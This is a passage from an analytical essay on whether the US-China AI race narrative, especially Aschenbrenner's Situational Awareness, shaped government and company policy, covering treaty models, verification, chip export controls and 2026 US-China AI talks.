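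Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. The threat of future retaliation can then deter both from cheating, but only if they can detect it. The game also ends with AGI, so nobody can punish a country that has already reached it by cheating. This is a problem for any treaty, and it is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post responding to Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be 50%. One reader pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might consider winning as important as avoiding catastrophe.

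In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that a race is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a clear lead. But in some of their cases, the leader slows down and the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A lead might therefore allow America to be careful while China races on.

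These models also suggest that Clare separated narratives from incentives too sharply. Roussel and colleagues note that governments act on the losses they perceive. An official who believes Aschenbrenner will see a huge difference between coming first and second, while one who mainly fears losing control of AI will see a huge danger in racing. These beliefs favour different choices, so a narrative can change what a government does without changing the technology. But if superintelligence would be decisive and easy to control, a government persuaded to hold back would have made a terrible mistake.

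### Inspection, sabotage and shared research

An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without learning enough to threaten the country they inspect. Inspection is easier when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which other countries could easily observe.

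The distinction between commercial AI and work towards superintelligence is probably not so clear. A company could use the same data centre for both, and a coding assistant sold to ordinary businesses can also speed up AI research. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore delay superintelligence by several years, but it probably could not hold for ever.

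The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on threats more than trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that states will disable a rival's project rather than let it gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The three agree with Futerman that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a disaster, and they expect it would typically end in "extreme escalation". But they base this conclusion on national security, as the superpowers did when they limited their missile defences.

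Their standoff may not be stable either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it requires each side to be able to see what the other is building and sabotage it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories would make such sabotage harder. Futerman told a commenter that he was unsure whether better security was a good idea, because a country that expects its rival to steal its work has less to gain from racing.

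Rendall and colleagues are sceptical of both a healthy lead and a treaty. For Aschenbrenner's plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking, and then either give in to American pressure or lose a war without inflicting unacceptable losses on America. The US government would also have to care about safety when the time came, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little sign of doing so. They see shared safety research as more feasible, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

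A country can share research like this without inspections or much trust, so "breakout" is no objection to it. But in RAND's model, safety research lowers *c*, the cost of a reckless race, and if *c* falls below the gain from accelerating, both countries will want to race again. That race would be less likely to end in catastrophe but harder to stop.

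## Has the race narrative shaped what governments and companies did?

American talk of an AI race with China is about seven years older than *Situational Awareness*. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed at once. Aschenbrenner's essay came out in June 2024, so it can't have influenced what officials did about AI before then, and much of what they did afterwards may have been influenced more by people who had been making similar arguments for years. Futerman could therefore be right that the race narrative changes what governments do, but wrong that this essay mattered much.

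### Who promoted the race, and why

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the narrative. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based largely on the paper and covers much of the same history. The evidence includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony and lobbying documents. It shows who promoted the race narrative and what they wanted in return, but not what governments would have done without it.

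The companies wanted different things. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year OpenAI sent the government proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

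The race narrative can't fully explain what governments did, because people use it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has invoked China to ask for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since both companies appeal to beating China, that appeal doesn't explain why a government would side with one over the other.

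The chip controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that ideas about a race changed policy. They restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A year earlier, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had warned of China's progress and asked for tighter controls. Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. After ChatGPT's release that November, the belief spread further among officials. Members of President Biden's team later told Axios that they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

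This was Aschenbrenner's strategic argument in outline, and officials were acting on it before he published. Some of them came from the AI safety community. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy in the White House before he ran RAND, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and another think tank whose former staff helped to design the controls. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Futerman hoped that safety researchers would use their influence to make governments think about humanity, but several had already used it to hold back China.

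Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the race. According to Transformer, his fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Such companies gain when people expect the trillion-dollar build-out he called for, so he can profit from other people's belief in his forecast long before anyone knows whether it was right. This doesn't make him insincere, since anyone who believed the forecast would want to own the same shares.

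### What officials wrote

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and distinguished two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Some texts name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action, while others describe possible harms and call for precautions.

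American officials framed AI in different ways. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20% of the coded passages and "militarization" less than 2%. In the report of the defence commission that Schmidt chaired, "regulation" made up 3% and "militarization" 11%, and the text mentioned China 696 times. Most of the technical experts in the sample spoke of a danger to all of humanity, but Aschenbrenner was an exception. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read his essay much as Futerman does, as a warning that rivals such as China threaten the United States as the representative of the "free world". His view was closer to the commission's than to that of most of the other experts. This may have helped him find readers in Washington, but it also means that he was telling some of them what they already thought.

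The 25 texts show attempts at securitisation but contain little about whether audiences accepted them. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it partly for the speakers' prominence.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless make an argument that Futerman should take seriously. They think the effect of securitisation depends less on whether people want to protect the nation or humanity than on what they see as the threat and what they do about it. Suppose a government, to protect its own citizens, makes developers add safeguards against terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. People in other countries are safer too. Even a rule that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies may keep those models from terrorists. National securitisation is most dangerous when governments see each other as the threat.

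Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official American, European and Chinese documents from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words appear near each other. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely linked to "stability". In the European texts, "safety" was linked to "health", and in the American ones to "robustness" and "reliability". On this evidence, American and Chinese officials who agree to discuss AI safety might mean different things by it.

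The American result is fragile, though. Guo and Zhang slid a fifteen-word window through each text and counted the windows in which two words appeared together. A word that occurs once should fall into about fifteen windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly fifteen, so the finding about how Americans understand safety seems to rest on a single use of each word. The documents also include Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, which are mostly about regulation, so rivalry between the powers unsurprisingly hardly appears in the results.

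Race language was common in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a shared assumption of the Senate's oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. One senator worried about how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy" when China was insisting on AI that reflected the Communist Party's values. Such remarks make it harder to attribute later race language in Congress to Aschenbrenner.

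### After the essay

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This closely resembles the Project in the essays, and the timing suggests a connection. *Against racing to AGI* mentions that the essays have "reportedly been influential in US policy circles", but it lists them and the commission's advice as separate examples of race thinking and does not say that one led to the other. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also older than the essays. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official eventually decided that this was a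 sales pitch. The commission could therefore have reached its recommendation without reading Aschenbrenner.

The race narrative appeared most plainly in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". But the plan has little in common with the Project. It aims to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage states from passing their own AI laws and have government departments buy more AI. Futerman expected the narrative to push safety work aside by moving decisions into a secretive government programme, but in 2025 officials used it mostly to argue that the government should leave companies alone.

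It isn't clear that the narrative caused this either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. But R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision, even if it may have justified it. Sacks and several other officials came from technology investment, where hostility to regulation didn't depend on competition with China. Invoking the race also didn't always work. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose the race, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records.

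The best evidence for the link between American words and Chinese behaviour is one anecdote. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to its opening line and complained that it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is what Futerman would predict, but it is one person's remark. That person had a reason to blame Washington and might have lost the argument anyway.

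In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a more direct harm at home. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the supposed race to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail ordinary safety standards. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power first decide how much risk the public will accept, then test whether a system stays below that level. With AI, the developers have largely taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable. But Khlaaf and Myers West point out that American researchers worked out these methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. A real race did not stop the United States from developing strict safety standards, so race talk alone doesn't explain why it would abandon them now.

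### Chips for sale

In March 2025, Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the widely predicted securitisation had barely begun. He treated it as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one end and the internet near the other. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and he saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a huge scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses and risks, though he could have called it a strategic victory. OpenAI stressed the geopolitics instead.

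Leicht thinks the government had good reasons not to take over AI development. AI companies were already competing hard and making fast progress with private money, so a takeover would have put at risk a technology in which America was ahead. The atomic bomb was different because nobody would have built it without the state. A takeover would also have been expensive and would have angered Trump's supporters in the technology industry, who wanted the government to leave them alone.

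Stargate is also awkward for Futerman's suggestion that AGI might cost so much that only a government which had securitised AI would pay for it. Private investors have so far paid for much larger projects than he assumed they would. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the need to stay competitive in the race helps to justify projects like Stargate, so the narrative may still have attracted money, though the investors also expect to sell the product.

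The strongest evidence that the administration did not believe Aschenbrenner is that it allowed chip sales to China. If it had thought a few months' lead would decide the survival of the free world, it would not have let its rival buy the means to catch up. It let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China in the same summer that it promised to win the race, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. It later allowed conditional sales of the more powerful H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government was not consistently racing.

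Futerman's argument needs officials to accept the belief that made Aschenbrenner's version of the race so dangerous, that AGI will arrive soon. For most of 2025, important officials rejected it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Officials still spoke of a "race" after the change of government, but without AGI as a finish line, a country wins by having the world use its products. David Sacks, another adviser, preferred Chinese AI that ran on American chips to Chinese AI that ran on Chinese ones.

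Leicht thought the predictions could still do harm. AI companies could use close ties with the security services to keep out new competitors, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Other people then adjusted their proposals to fit the change they expected, which made that change more likely. He also warned that an external shock could overcome all the barriers he listed.

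### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the idea of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction", since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. China's public plans mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", and China's main planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine.

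A government with a secret superintelligence project might publish the same plans, so Beijing's actions are better evidence. It had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led project would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

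China does want to be strong in AI. Wong (2025) reports in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country should "secure a competitive edge in AI", though Xi did not name the United States. In April 2026, China blocked Meta from buying Manus, a company with Chinese origins that had moved to Singapore, because officials considered its AI agents a sensitive technology. DeepSeek's V4 model, released the same month, reportedly works closely with Chinese-made chips. Zhang (2026) argues that American export controls raised costs for Chinese companies but also sped up their efforts to do without American hardware.

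This resembles the part of Futerman's mechanism that he left unexplained, in which American behaviour makes China compete harder. But Zhang attributes China's response to the loss of chips, and she describes a contest over supply chains and markets. That loss could make China want to produce its own chips even if nobody in Beijing had superintelligence in mind. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but might feel forced to if the American narrative takes hold.

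### Washington steps in

Leicht's barriers partly gave way in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

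These measures do not fit neatly into either kind of securitisation. Export controls keep technology from foreigners, which suggests that the government saw China or another adversary as the danger. But an official who only wanted to keep a model from China would have no obvious reason to care what it could do in American hands. Early access to every leading model makes most sense if the government is worried about the models themselves, though it could also give the security services a first chance to use them. The public can't easily tell which motive was behind the measures, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in November 2026. Futerman predicted this kind of secrecy, but he did not predict that the government would use its new powers to hold back American companies, which is hard to square with the belief that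 it is in a race for survival.

The chip rule that took effect on 19 November is easier to classify because the threat it addresses is clearly China. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The rule restricts customers because they are Chinese, whatever they plan to build.

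Yet the American and Chinese governments were also talking. In the spring of 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that he would lead possible talks with China about AI. In mid-September Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Later that month Xi came to Washington, and the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

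An incident channel reflects the view that AI could go wrong for both countries. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept rules only once America was clearly winning, and Futerman feared that race rhetoric would destroy the trust needed to agree on anything. The September agreement is some evidence against both views, but it is a small agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and mentions no limit on what either country may build.

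The two governments described the talks differently. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English announcement described the dialogue as being about artificial intelligence.
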